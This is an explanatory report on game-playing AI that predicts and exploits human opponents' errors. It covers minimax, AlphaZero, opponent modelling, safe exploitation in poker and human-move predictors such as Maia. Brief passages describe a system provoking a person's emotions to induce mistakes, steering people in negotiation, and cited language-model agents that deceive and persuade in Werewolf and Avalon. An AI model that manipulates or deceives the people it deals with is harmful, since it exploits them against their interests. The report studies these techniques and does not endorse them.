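# Game-playing AI that models and exploits human errors and emotions

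## How playing against a person differs from mastering a board game

A game-playing program can win by playing the game better than its opponent does or by exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, by van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck, describes these as knowledge of the game and knowledge of the opponent, and points out that a top grandmaster preparing for a match works on both. Research on chess and Go has concentrated on knowledge of the game, and programs now beat every human player without any information about the person they are playing. Opponent modelling, the study of how to predict a particular player and use the prediction, began later, and the paper dates serious research on it from the 1990s. It matters more in poker, salary negotiations and political arguments, where people's errors, habits and moods decide much of the result and perfect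 play may not even have a definition.

### How an engine chooses a move

Most chess programs descend from a method that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The machine lists its legal moves and the opponent's possible replies to each, then scores every resulting position. Under what is called the minimax rule, it assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, and plays the move whose worst outcome is best. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The choice does not depend on how White would fare against Black's weaker replies.

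The rule suits an opponent who never makes mistakes. Every chess position is in principle a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and Shannon imagined two perfect players who would look over the pieces and immediately either resign or agree to a draw. To them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move. For ordinary players, some won positions are easy to win and others are very hard, but only because people make mistakes.

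DeepMind's program AlphaZero replaced hand-written scoring with learning. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no advice on how to play. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result. To choose a move, the program simulates continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training. Within a simulation, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried. In matches, it plays the move it tried in the most simulations.

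The network starts from random settings and improves by self-play, with AlphaZero choosing the moves for both sides by the same search. When a game ends with result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training adjusts the network to make

(z − v)² − π · log p

as small as possible, with a further term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here π stands for the shares of simulations that the search gave to the various moves. The squared part pulls the estimate v toward the real result. The other part pulls the network's move probabilities toward the choices that the search reached by looking ahead. After 44 million such games, which took nine hours, AlphaZero played 100 games against the champion engine Stockfish, won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

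AlphaZero averages over the positions it has simulated, so it does not strictly apply minimax. But AlphaZero also plays the opponent in those simulations, and as the search shifts toward the opponent's best replies, the average moves toward the result of the best reply. The estimate v is biased in the same way because it comes from games between two copies of AlphaZero, and it does not reflect how a tired club player would handle the position.

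An engine of this kind punishes mistakes when they occur but does nothing to cause them. Exploiting an opponent, by contrast, means choosing an action because this opponent will probably answer it badly, even if the action is weaker against perfect play.

### A trap, with invented numbers

Suppose a chess program has two candidate moves. Move A is safe and wins 55% of the time. Move B sets a trap. If the opponent finds the one good reply, B wins only 35% of the time; if the opponent misses it, B wins 80%. Write p for the probability that the opponent finds the reply. Then B is worth

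0.35p + 0.80(1 − p) = 0.80 − 0.45p.

Against an opponent who finds the right reply 40% of the time, the trap, move B, wins 62% of games and is clearly the better move. The two moves are equally good when p, the chance that the opponent finds the reply, is about 56%, and above that B is worse. An engine that assumes perfect replies sets p to 1 and rates B at 35%, so it never plays B, regardless of the opponent.

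The missing quantity is p. A system that estimates it has an opponent model, a prediction of what a particular opponent, or kind of opponent, will do next. Van den Herik and colleagues describe a crude version in 1970s chess programs, the "contempt factor". It led a program to accept a draw against a stronger opponent even when half a pawn ahead, and to decline one against a weaker opponent even from a slightly worse position. The contempt factor modeled only the opponent's overall strength. Later engines go further and deliberately play for human error.

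### Safe play and profitable play

Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. It has no hidden information, because both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the other cannot see, so good play requires some deliberate unpredictability. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that the best strategy requires bluffing even in a simplified version of poker.

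Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the remaining terms with numbers. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A player who chooses among the three shapes at random, with equal probability, averages zero against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee a higher average, so zero is the value of the game. Choosing at random in this way is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game is one that guarantees an average of at least the game's value against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance.

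Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given way of playing, is to throw paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round. That average is the opponent's exploitability, which is how much a perfectly informed adversary could win against a strategy beyond the game's value. The equilibrium player still averages zero against this opponent. But a player who always throws paper would lose every round to someone who always throws scissors.

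According to van den Herik and colleagues, a random player finishes in the middle of the table in rock-paper-scissors tournaments between programs, while strong entrants predict their opponents and try to stay unpredictable themselves. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) points to an asymmetry behind such results, which is that making one's own choices random is easy, but recognising that an opponent's choices are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

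### The guessing machines of the 1950s

People are poor at choosing randomly, and two machines built at Bell Laboratories exploited this in the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin. David Hagelbarger and Shannon each built a relay machine to play against colleagues, and Breazu, Volovici and colleagues later rebuilt both in software (*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, 2020).

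Hagelbarger's machine tracked whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its choice, and whether it had won the last round. These made eight possible situations, and for each one a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or switching would have won recently. Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays and defined the eight situations from the human player's side. It looked for a reaction that the player had repeated in the same situation and predicted that the player would repeat it again, a rule that Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces from Shannon's memo. Until it found such a reaction, the machine guessed at random.

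Shannon's machine, which had 16 bits of memory, beat everyone who played it, according to a South China Morning Post review of a book on the subject. This is an anecdote about laboratory colleagues, so it doesn't establish a success rate. Breazu and colleagues tried their own predictor on a few people and found that it usually won, but they withheld the scores because these varied so much from person to person. There is clearer evidence that the machines relied on players' habits. In *Mind Reader*, Satat pitted a modern version against a random number generator, which has no habits to find, and the machine had no advantage, guessing wrong half the time over 997 rounds.

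LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark in the memo that the machine came closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a character wins the same guessing game by studying opponents' outward signs. The machine could not see faces, but it sorted its memory entirely by how a person behaved after winning and after losing, so it could exploit the effects of frustration or confidence without representing either.

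### What negotiation and persuasion add

Shannon observed in *Computers and Automata* that the rules of a game give a machine a sharply limited environment and a clearly defined goal. In a negotiation, the environment is less limited and the goal is less clearly defined. Suppose a seller would accept no less than 9,000 dollars for a car, and a buyer would pay no more than 12,000. These limits are called their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so the game is not zero-sum, but they still compete over the 3,000-dollar difference, and each has to guess the other's limit.

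Minimax is a poor strategy for the seller here. The most damaging reply to any offer is for the buyer to walk away, and a seller who always assumed this would see no point in bargaining. Yet a buyer who could have the car for 10,500 dollars gives up 1,500 dollars by leaving. Equilibrium play also loses its guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games, because there may be several equilibria, and a player who follows one is not protected if the other player follows another. A player can therefore hardly avoid making some estimate of the other person. Van den Herik and colleagues make the point with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. A model of the opponent in that game has to include how willing the opponent is to cooperate.

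Negotiation also allows far more moves than a board game. A typical chess position has about 30, but a negotiator can say anything, and one sentence may make an offer, conceal a deadline and flatter the listener. Some games also allow this kind of open-ended talk, such as Werewolf and Avalon, party games in which players hide their roles and argue over who is lying. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites language-model agents that deceive, persuade and form alliances in both. Those games end with a winner, but someone trying to change a stranger's mind about a tax or a vaccine may not know what the stranger cares about, and the stranger may not be sure either.

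A person's feelings directly affect the result. A buyer who is insulted by an offer of $10,500 may refuse it and lose $1,500. A model that predicts the buyer's choice from profit alone will get it wrong.

### What a system needs in order to exploit a person

Four abilities seem necessary, and a system may have some without the others.

A program playing against a person has to predict that person's choices, including their errors. Even predictions about people in general can help. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* recounts how the psychologist Louis Goodfellow asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to make up a sequence of five heads or tails, and 78% of them began with heads. Knowing the individual can help much more. In the chess example, suppose half of all opponents always find the good reply to the trap and half never do. A program that knows only the average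 will play the trap against everyone and win 57.5% of its games. A program that can tell the two groups apart will play the safe move against the first group and the trap against the second, and win 67.5%. Bad estimates can reduce the program's chances of winning. If it estimates a 40% chance that an opponent will find the reply, but the true chance is 70%, it will play the trap and win 48.5% of the time, when the safe move would have been better.

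A second requirement is that the system choose actions that take advantage of its predictions. It demonstrates this when it picks an action it would avoid against a perfect opponent and does better against the real one as a result. Winning alone is not enough. AlphaZero would easily beat almost any human at chess, but the score would not be evidence that it was exploiting its opponent's errors.

The third difference is emotion. Shannon noted in 1950 that human players blunder out of over-confidence in won positions and out of defeatism and self-recrimination in lost ones, and he listed freedom from such errors among a machine's advantages. An opponent can also use emotional tactics, which means showing, reading or provoking an emotion to change what the other side does. Noticing that a player is rattled gives a better estimate of p, the chance that the player finds the good reply. Provoking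 the player can also change p. If annoyance lowers it from 60% to 40%, the trap's value rises from 53%, just below the safe move's, to 62%.

The last requirement is to steer a person over many turns, through situations that the training data did not cover. The chess trap needs only one wrong reply, but a negotiator may need five or six predictable responses in a row. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a plan that depends on five of them succeeds about one time in three. Revising the plan along the way helps. But an unusual tactic tends to produce unusual behaviour, so the harder a system steers, the less the person's behaviour may resemble the data it learned from. People also notice when they are being manipulated, and a buyer who has caught one trick will be more suspicious of the next friendly remark.

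## Theory: what exploiting an opponent gains and what it risks

Always throwing paper exploits someone who favours rock, but it leaves the exploiter open to scissors. In any two-player zero-sum game, only equilibrium strategies guarantee the game's value, so a player who abandons them to exploit one opponent gives some other opponent a way to win. If a game has several equilibrium strategies, a player can choose the one that earns most from a weak opponent without losing that guarantee. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies don't offer this choice because each has only one equilibrium strategy.

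*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) quantifies the tradeoff between gain and risk in matching pennies. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the player trying to match predicts that the opponent will show heads. The matching player shows heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ runs from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (complete trust in the prediction). If the prediction is right, the matching player averages λ, which is 1 − λ less than the best response would score. If the opponent shows tails, the average is −λ, which is 1 + λ less than the best response. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for every λ, and the paper proves that no strategy can reduce the first without increasing the second.

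Matching pennies has only two actions. Where there are more, some ways of exploiting a prediction are much less dangerous than others.

### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), proposed a way of finding the less dangerous ones, which they called the restricted Nash response. They imagine facing a new version of a familiar poker program and expecting it to play perhaps 75% of hands as the old one did. Their method turns this doubt into a modified game. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and with probability 1 − p the opponent may play anything, including whatever hurts the exploiter most. The restricted Nash response is the exploiter's equilibrium strategy in the modified game. In other words, it makes

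p · (average result against the model) + (1 − p) · (worst average result against anyone)

as large as possible. At p = 0 this gives ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it gives the best response to the model.

The player in the earlier example is modelled as throwing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this model, rock scores 0 on average, paper +1/4 and scissors −1/4.

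| p | Restricted Nash response | Average per round against the model | Worst case per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | rock, paper and scissors 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| above 8/9 | always paper | +1/4 | −1 |

Under the formula, the mixture of rock and paper scores p/6 − (1 − p)/3, or p/2 − 1/3, which exceeds the equilibrium's score of zero when p is above 2/3. Always throwing paper scores p/4 − (1 − p), or 5p/4 − 1, which exceeds the mixture's score when p is above 8/9. A player whose trust in the model, p, is below 2/3 should therefore ignore it and play the equilibrium.

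Between the thresholds, the player hedges by mixing in rock, which breaks even on average against the modeled opponent and beats scissors, the throw that beats paper. The mixture keeps two-thirds of the available profit and cuts the worst loss by two-thirds. A cruder hedge would be to toss a biased coin each round to decide between equilibrium play and throwing paper. With the same worst case of −1/3, that earns only 1/12 per round, half as much as the mixture.

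Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. A strategy that did would score higher on the formula, but the restricted response already has the highest possible score.

### What happened in Texas Hold'em

They tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed their strategies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6 billion states. To model a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each situation. Where they had no data, they assumed it would call. They then computed a best response and a restricted response to each of seven programs, choosing p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets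 per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

The table gives winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven programs. "All eight" means the seven plus a near-equilibrium program, whose winnings from each target are in the last column.

| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: against all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: against all eight | Near-equilibrium program: against target |
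|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best responses won heavily from the programs they were built for and did badly against others. A60 was a failed experiment so weak that it lost 2,170 millibets per hand to its own best response, yet it beat the best responses to all six other programs. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, but the best response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than S1239's own best response did. With restricted responses, the difference was about 5%.

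The restricted responses gave up most of the profit from A60 and A80 but still won several times as much from them as the near-equilibrium program did. Against all eight opponents, however, their averages ranged from 43 to 78, while the near-equilibrium program averaged 56. Using one restricted response against everyone was therefore worth about as much as equilibrium play, and the profit came from choosing the right response for each opponent.

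In a further test, an algorithm chose among four prepared responses during matches of 1,000 hands. None of the responses had been prepared for two of the opponents, Bluffbot and Monash, which came from other developers. When the algorithm chose among restricted responses, it won more from these two than the near-equilibrium program did, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses. This is some evidence that programs share weaknesses, but little evidence about people, who were not among the opponents. A person playing a hundred hands an hour around the clock would need more than five years to supply 5 million hands.

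### Trusting the model only where there are data

Using a single value of p assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this can fail badly against Orange, a slightly over-aggressive poker program that a perfect exploiter could beat by 28 millibets per hand in the simplified game. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising p made the restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable. Even a million recorded hands of Orange playing against itself were useless. Orange avoided many situations in those games, and an exploiter with unusual tactics leads it into them, where the model has no data and simply assumes that Orange will call.

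Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets p separately at each decision point according to how often the researchers have seen the opponent act there. In one version, p rises in equal steps from zero with no observations to its maximum with ten. Where there are no observations, the exploiter prepares for the opponent's most damaging play. Against Orange, this version produced useful strategies from any quantity of data and even from the self-play records, although 100 or 1,000 hands added very little profit. Another version, which set p to its maximum after a single observation, still did worse against the real Orange as that maximum increased.

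The researchers behind these models could see both players' cards after every hand, an advantage that poker players lack because folded hands stay hidden at a real table. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) addresses hidden hands by keeping the expected result of every strategy, including those played only to gather information, above a fixed minimum. Hidden cards can still make the model worse and reduce the profit, but they cannot lower that minimum.

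### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted and data-biased responses both accept some risk in advance. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) found a way to exploit an opponent while guaranteeing the game's value over the whole match. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

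The method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that leave the opponent worse off even against equilibrium play. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because every throw averages zero against a random player. Suppose the game had a fourth throw, "blank", that lost to the other three and was therefore a gift. The exploiter starts with a balance of zero and plays rock, paper and scissors at random. If the opponent throws blank, the exploiter wins a point and the balance rises to 1. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, so the exploiter can now safely try it for a round. If the opponent answers with scissors, the balance returns to zero and the exploiter is no worse off than at the start.

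In poker, the exploiter has to separate an opponent's gifts from luck. After each hand, it calculates what the opponent would have earned on average by making the observed plays with the revealed cards and playing perfectly everywhere else. It adds to its balance only the amount by which this average falls short of the game's value, so winnings from lucky cards don't count.

The calculation also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for large forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure the balance against the worst-case result of the approximate strategy the player starts with. Their version guarantees a worst-case result at least as good as the starting strategy's, and they tested it on simplified forms of poker.

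Strict safety would forbid any attempt to exploit the rock-lover in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, since no opponent can give a gift in that game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that relaxing this requirement slightly is enough to allow exploitation. It proves that in games of value zero whose equilibrium strategy uses every action, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player can limit the total expected loss to a constant, however long the match, while winning an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds against an exploitable opponent. The constant hardly matters over thousands of rounds, but in a match of twenty it may be larger than anything the exploiter could win.

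### Opponents with a known bias

An opponent with a completely regular habit is much easier to exploit. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) prove that several types of such opponents lose nearly every round, even to an exploiter who does not know which actions beat which and never finds out who won. The exploiter sees only the opponent's moves but knows what kind of bias the opponent has. The proofs cover symmetric zero-sum games in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other.

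One of these opponents commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome that has not come up for a while is due. This opponent expects the exploiter's least-used throw and plays whatever beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter can stop throwing rock. The opponent then keeps expecting rock and plays paper every time, so the exploiter wins every round with scissors. The exploiter first needs a few rounds to discover which throws win and to make rock its least-used throw. In a game with n actions, Blum and Dutz's procedure wins every round from round 3n onward, which is round 9 in rock-paper-scissors.

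Another opponent plays win-stay lose-shift, repeating an action after a win and moving to the next in a fixed order after a loss. If the opponent also moves to the next action after a tie, the exploiter loses or ties at most 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds in a game with n actions, however long the match lasts. In rock-paper-scissors, the limit is 13 rounds.

Predicting the opponent is not always enough when the exploiter does not know the game. Someone who plays the same action every round is predictable, but their play doesn't reveal which action would beat it. Blum and Dutz describe two opponents whom the exploiter cannot tell apart. One always plays the best reply to the exploiter's last move, and the other plays the worst reply in a game with the wins and losses reversed. Any move that wins against one loses against the other, so the exploiter cannot guarantee a profit, even though it could easily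 beat either opponent if it knew which one it faced.

The paper contains proofs and no experiments, and its opponents never act at random. Blum and Dutz leave random strategies to future work. They cite research in which people playing rock-paper-scissors were more likely to repeat a throw after winning and to move to the next one after losing, but this is only a tendency, and the proofs assume opponents who always follow a rule. Suppose a person who has just lost moves to the next throw half the time and otherwise chooses evenly between the other two. That person is as predictable as the rock-lover, and the best response earns a quarter of a point on average in such rounds, far less than winning all of them would.

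### Two methods from 2026

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker-playing neural network that reads the complete record of earlier hands against its current opponent. It learned by trial and error against strong past versions of itself, a wider set of past versions, and hand-written weak players. One weak player raises 95% of the time, another always calls, and a third nearly always folds.

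In Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game, the network won 1.10 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit) from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same network, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half the profit therefore came from adapting to the particular opponent, and the rest from a style that beats weak players in general. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, hiding the earlier hands cut winnings from 0.38 to 0.09 against the familiar players and from 0.10 to 0.03 against the new ones.

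The network came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc. That is a weak test of safety, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adjust to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws paper also breaks even against a random opponent. The weak players didn't adapt to the network either. All but one followed fixed rules, and the exception switched between two styles every 50 hands, whatever the network did.

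The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates how much a strategy could lose before using it. It starts with equilibrium play and, in Leduc, counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation. It accepts a habit as real only when a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals are wide enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during a match at 5% or less. The program then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data, computes restricted responses for several values of p, and calculates the most that any opponent could win from each. It plays a response only if that amount is within a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. This last check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the profit but cannot push the expected loss past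 the limit.

The main test used 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, with 800 hands per match. By the end of the matches, the program was gaining 0.209 chips per hand, compared with 1.169 for a best response with perfect knowledge, and it made a profit against 13 of the 24 opponents. A rival program used the same model but played a full best response half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but an informed opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips per hand from it.

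Some of the missing profit is due to the budget, and some to slow learning. The program needs about a thousand observations to establish that an opponent does something 28% of the time when equilibrium play would do it 10% of the time, but an 800-hand match supplies only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. Among the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread across the whole game, the program found something to exploit in only one within 800 hands, in five within 2,400 and in seven within 5,000. It can also fail to exploit large errors. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but in a situation so rare that the program won nothing from them in 800 hands.

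Li and Huang expect human errors to be small and scattered, so this method would be slow to exploit people. They ran a smaller test on 12 partly trained, unscripted programs, but did not test the method on people. A system could start with a better guess if it first learned from records of human choices, as some laboratory systems do.

### Opponents who adapt or pretend

People who keep losing with rock eventually stop throwing it, and a clever player may have thrown it only to mislead the exploiter. Suppose a player favours rock in the usual proportions for 40 rounds against an exploiter who always throws paper, losing 10 points on average. If the player then switches to scissors, they gain a point per round, so they come out ahead if the exploiter takes more than 10 rounds to notice. If the exploiter instead plays the mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper, the player loses about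 6.7 points in the first 40 rounds and then gains only a third of a point per round on average, so they need 20 rounds to break even.

The more mechanically a system learns, the easier it is to mislead. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies repeated games in which one player learns by an algorithm and the other can anticipate how it will react to each experience. The second player can choose moves to influence what the first learns, as well as for their immediate payoff. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes existing exploitation methods as often vulnerable to modelling errors and to this kind of deception.

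Li and Huang tried the deception on their own program. A scripted opponent played badly at first, then switched to the most damaging replies once the program had begun to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match with the budget, while a version without one lost 1.25. Against an opponent that always knew the program's current strategy and played the best response to it, the version without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the budgeted program's expected loss never exceeded 0.064 chips on any hand.

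Worst-case opponents are harsher than most people would be. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability does not account for how likely the worst case is, and that it can poorly predict results in actual matches. Few people could work out the most damaging reply to a poker strategy, let alone use it in every hand. An exploiter that guards against the most damaging reply may therefore win less from people than it safely could. How much less depends on how fast people notice and adapt, which experiments against scripted opponents cannot measure.

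### Why the guarantees fail in bargaining

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever the opponent gains, the exploiter loses. Johanson and colleagues use this in their proof. When the opponent chooses freely in the modified game, the choices that best serve the opponent are also the worst ones for the exploiter. This is not true of the sale of a car, which is not zero-sum. A buyer who wants a good price behaves differently from one who wants to hurt the seller, and the seller would have to guard against each separately.

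Outside two-player zero-sum games, players can also do badly when each follows a strategy from a different equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, any pair of equilibrium strategies yields the game's value. Suppose that in the car sale, where the reservation prices are 9,000 and 12,000 dollars, the seller and the buyer each write down a price, and the car sells at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. It is an equilibrium for both to write 11,500, since neither can gain by changing the figure alone, and the same is true of 10,000. But if the seller writes 11,500 and the buyer writes 10,000, there is no sale, although each has played an equilibrium strategy. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that equilibrium play can earn arbitrarily little outside two-player zero-sum games.

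A loss budget like Li and Huang's would not help the seller choose a price, because the worst case at every price is a refusal. Suppose the buyer is certain to accept 10,500 dollars, which gives the seller a profit of 1,500 over the reservation price. A price of 11,500 would give a profit of 2,500, so it is better if the buyer is more than 60% likely to accept it. The seller can judge that likelihood only with an opponent model, and has no guaranteed profit if the model is wrong.

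Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance also does not work in bargaining, because in their games the exploiter always gains from an opponent's mistake. When a buyer walks out over an offer of 10,500 dollars, the seller loses 1,500 dollars too.

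## Records of human play: how well mistakes can be predicted

A poker program that starts with no knowledge of its opponent may need a thousand observations to confirm a single habit. Far more data already exists for chess, where the website Lichess has published more than a billion of its users' games, with each player's rating and clock times. Researchers have used these records to build human-move predictors, models trained to predict the move a person will play, including mistakes.

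### From the best move to the likely move

A human-move predictor can use the same kind of network as a strong engine. AlphaZero's training raises the probability the network gives to moves its own search prefers. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) kept the network design but replaced the self-play games with human ones, so that training raises the probability of whatever move the person chose, even if it was a mistake such as leaving the queen undefended.

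Maia is a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. Maia doesn't search ahead through possible moves. Search is essential to AlphaZero's strength, but adding it to Maia lowered the share of human moves predicted correctly by 5 to 10 percentage points.

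A weakened chess engine makes plenty of mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. Many chess sites produce an easier opponent by restricting how far ahead the engine can look. Versions of Stockfish restricted in this way chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, and the strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players. Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, reached 46%. Maia reached almost 53%, and each of its nine versions did best on players near the rating it had learned from.

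Three later systems changed the network's input. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can make different predictions for a beginner and an expert in the same position. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million games (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). It predicts the next move from all the moves before it, as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. It also predicts how long the player will think and when the player will resign. Its time estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with the real times, and it resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on. Maia-3, released in May 2026, processes the board as 64 separate squares and takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026).

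All four have results on Zhang and colleagues' test set of 884,049 positions from fast online games. The set leaves out the first five moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

| Predictor | Year | Network size (parameters) | Human moves guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 92 million across all versions | 51.6% |
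| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Six years of work therefore improved predictions by 5.5 points. Monroe and colleagues think predictions for weaker players are close to a ceiling of about 50%, because these players are inconsistent and may choose a different move when they see the same position again. The room for improvement is in predicting the strongest players, for whom Maia-3 beat the best earlier model without search by up to five points.

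Some of the progress came from including earlier positions in the input. A small version of Maia-3 scored 54.0% when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the previous seven, and the gain was largest for weak players. In principle, a chess position contains nearly everything needed to choose the best move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the earlier positions help because they carry information about the player. If so, even a predictor trained on the general population adapts slightly to the individual during a game.

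### Why the top guess is the wrong score for an exploiter

A predictor that is right 57% of the time is much better than chance, since a typical position offers about 30 legal moves and a random guess among them would be right about 3% of the time. This percentage counts only how often players chose the move the model rated most likely, and ignores the probabilities the model assigned. If players at some level split 40%, 35% and 25% among three moves in a position, no model can guess right more than 40% of the time there, even if it predicts those proportions exactly.

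The invented trap from the start of the report shows why a model's probabilities matter as well as its top guess. The safe move wins 55% of games, and the trap wins 80% if the opponent misses the good reply and 35% otherwise. Suppose the opponent finds the reply 51% of the time. One model gives the good reply a probability of 51% and another gives it 90%. It is the top guess of both models, so both are right 51% of the time. But a program that uses the first model will set the trap and win 57% of its games, while a program that uses the second will value the trap at under 40% and play safe.

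Negative log-likelihood distinguishes the two models. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the move the person actually played. Lower is better, and confident errors raise the score sharply. If there is only one wrong reply, the first model scores 0.69 and the second 1.18.

### Predicting the mistakes themselves

The bad moves that an exploitative program profits from are harder to predict than good ones. A position often has just one good move, such as recapturing a piece, and many bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, but that its accuracy generally fell as the human moves got worse.

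McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network separate from Maia to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, defined as one that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On a test set in which half of the moves were blunders, the network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position. Adding the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. Maia's move predictions did far worse at this task. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players would blunder, and was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that grouping many people's decisions removes some of the noise. However, these common positions come almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games, so they mostly leave out the middle, where players meet unfamiliar problems.

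In real games, fewer than half of all moves are blunders. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder, and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and sound moves. Then only 22% of its warnings will come before an actual blunder. That is more than double the ordinary rate, but the hypothetical trap is worth setting only if the opponent misses the reply more than 44% of the time. A program relying on these warnings would need traps that lose little when the opponent sees through them. It would also need to know which blunder was coming, which the warnings don't show.

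### Predicting one person

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took a finished Maia network and continued its training on the games of one player at a time. For 400 players, this raised accuracy by four to five points on average over the version of Maia that suited each player best. The gain depended heavily on how much each person had played:

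| Games by the player | Nearest general Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

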